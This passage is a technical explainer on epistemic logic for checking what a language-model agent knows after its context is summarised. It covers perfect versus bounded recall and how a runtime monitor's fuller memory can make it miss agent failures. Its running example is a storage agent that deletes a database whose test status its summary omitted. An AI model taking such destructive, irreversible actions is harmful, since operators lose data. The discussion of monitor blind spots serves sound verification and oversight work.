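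### Rules that mention knowledge more than once

The ordering result requires that φ contain no K, because when φ contains K, an agent with less memory can know φ while an agent with more memory does not. For example, K¬K test(B) means that the agent knows that it does not know B's status. At step 40 this is true of an agent that has only the summary. With perfect recall, K test(B) is true, so K¬K test(B) is false.

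Nested knowledge claims are harmless in formulas without negation. Belardinelli and colleagues consider formulas built from basic statements, "and", "or", K, and claims that some possible future exists. They prove that if such a formula is true with one window, it stays true with a longer one and with perfect recall. This covers "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows φ", provided that both agents' memories grow. They also assume that a basic statement true of a history remains true when the history is extended.

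Other rules require knowledge of one thing and ignorance of another. Suppose an agent may approve a refund only if it knows that the charge was a duplicate and does not know who the customer is:

approve → K duplicate ∧ ¬K customer

Assuming too much memory could wrongly satisfy the first condition, and assuming too little could wrongly satisfy the second. The engineer can use two memories, one that certainly contains no more than the agent remembers and one that certainly contains no less:

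approve → K_low duplicate ∧ ¬K_high customer

If this version holds, so does the original, but if it fails, the original may still be true, and the engineer needs a more exact description of the agent's memory. In *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues accept a similar limitation for a logic of what agents can achieve. Checking that logic is undecidable when agents have perfect recall but incomplete information, so the paper uses bounded recall and a third truth value. The resulting algorithm is sound but does not always reach a verdict.

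### The monitor's memory and the agent's

A monitor is a program that watches a system as it runs and raises an alarm if something breaks a rule. It has a memory of its own, which it can easily confuse with the agent's. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* and Bollig's lecture notes both define knowledge by comparing complete sequences of observations. In Bollig's notation, w is a history, k is a step, and obs keeps what the agent can see:

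(w, k) ⊨ Kφ if and only if (w′, k) ⊨ φ for every history w′ with obs(w′₁ … w′_k) = obs(w₁ … w_k)

Defining K by comparing whole observation sequences of equal length assumes synchrony and perfect recall. Under this definition, compaction adds an observation and removes none. At step 40 the sequence therefore still contains the user's message from step 3, so K test(B) is true regardless of what the summary omitted.

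The hiring example in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* shows when this matters. An applicant applies for a job in every round and sees the recruiter's preferences afterwards. An applicant who gets no offer must know which attributes would have led to one. The current round's observation is enough for that, so the applicant doesn't need to remember earlier rounds. But under this definition, an applicant in round 40 also knows why it failed in round 3, even if it is a language-model agent whose context no longer mentions round 3.

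Bollig also constructs a knowledge monitor, a finite automaton that reads the agent's observations in order and accepts exactly when Kφ is true. It can be finite because it only has to track which possibilities the observations leave open. The automaton keeps this information in its own state, which the storage agent cannot consult. If the monitor allows the deletion at step 40 because "the agent knows", that decision rests on information in the monitor's state rather than the agent's, so the monitor will miss the failure that the company's rule is meant to catch.

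The remedy is to use two operators: K_m for the monitor, whose state is the full log, and K_a for the agent, whose state is its present text. If the log includes every text sent to the model, the monitor's state determines the agent's. By the ordering result, K_a φ → K_m φ for any φ without K, but the converse can fail. The monitor can still tell what the agent knows:

K_a φ → K_m K_a φ  and  ¬K_a φ → K_m ¬K_a φ

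The agent has the same text at every point the monitor considers possible, so K_a φ is true at all of these points or at none. To evaluate K_a φ, the monitor has to consider every history that could have led to the agent's present text, including those that the monitor's own log rules out. An engineer can do this with existing model checkers by treating the relevant part of the text (such as whether it contains the sentence about B) as the agent's present observation, and then choosing the semantics without memory.

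### The case for keeping perfect recall

The best argument for perfect recall is that an agent often needs only a small part of its history to know as much as if it remembered everything. According to *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018), it is well known that a bounded amount of information is often enough to evaluate knowledge under perfect recall. The main ingredient is the information set I, which contains the states the agent considers possible. In a synchronous system, it changes at each step as follows:

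new I = (states that can follow a state in I) ∩ (states that fit the new observation)

For the storage agent, this could be a table that marks each database as "test", "production" or "unknown". With an accurate table in its context, the agent would know as much about each database's current status as if it had the whole transcript.

Checking a rule under perfect recall can also take less computation than commonly thought. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that checking a formula takes only polynomial space if the formula never switches between different agents' knowledge and contains no past-time operators. The company's requirement meets both conditions. Bollig and colleagues explain that past-time operators make the problem harder because two histories can end in the same state after different events, so an observer also has to track what happened earlier.

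If the storage agent would not know B's status even with perfect recall, a better summary cannot help, and the agent needs another source of information.

These are good reasons to use perfect recall as an upper limit, but they do not justify assuming that an agent has it. The information set helps only if the software updates it correctly and keeps it in the text, and an ordinary summary guarantees neither. If the software does maintain such a table, the engineer can assume just that, which is a form of pinning, and does not need to assume perfect recall. The table also contains only the information its designer expected the agent to need, so a list of database statuses would not show who must approve a deletion.

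Perfect recall can describe the agent exactly through step 29 and still give the wrong answer at step 40, when the agent deletes the database. Its error is therefore not small and evenly spread, as it is in many useful idealisations. It is best to check the requirement twice, first with perfect recall and then with the text the agent actually has. For database B, the first check passes and the second fails, so the engineer knows that the information reached the agent and that the summary left it out.
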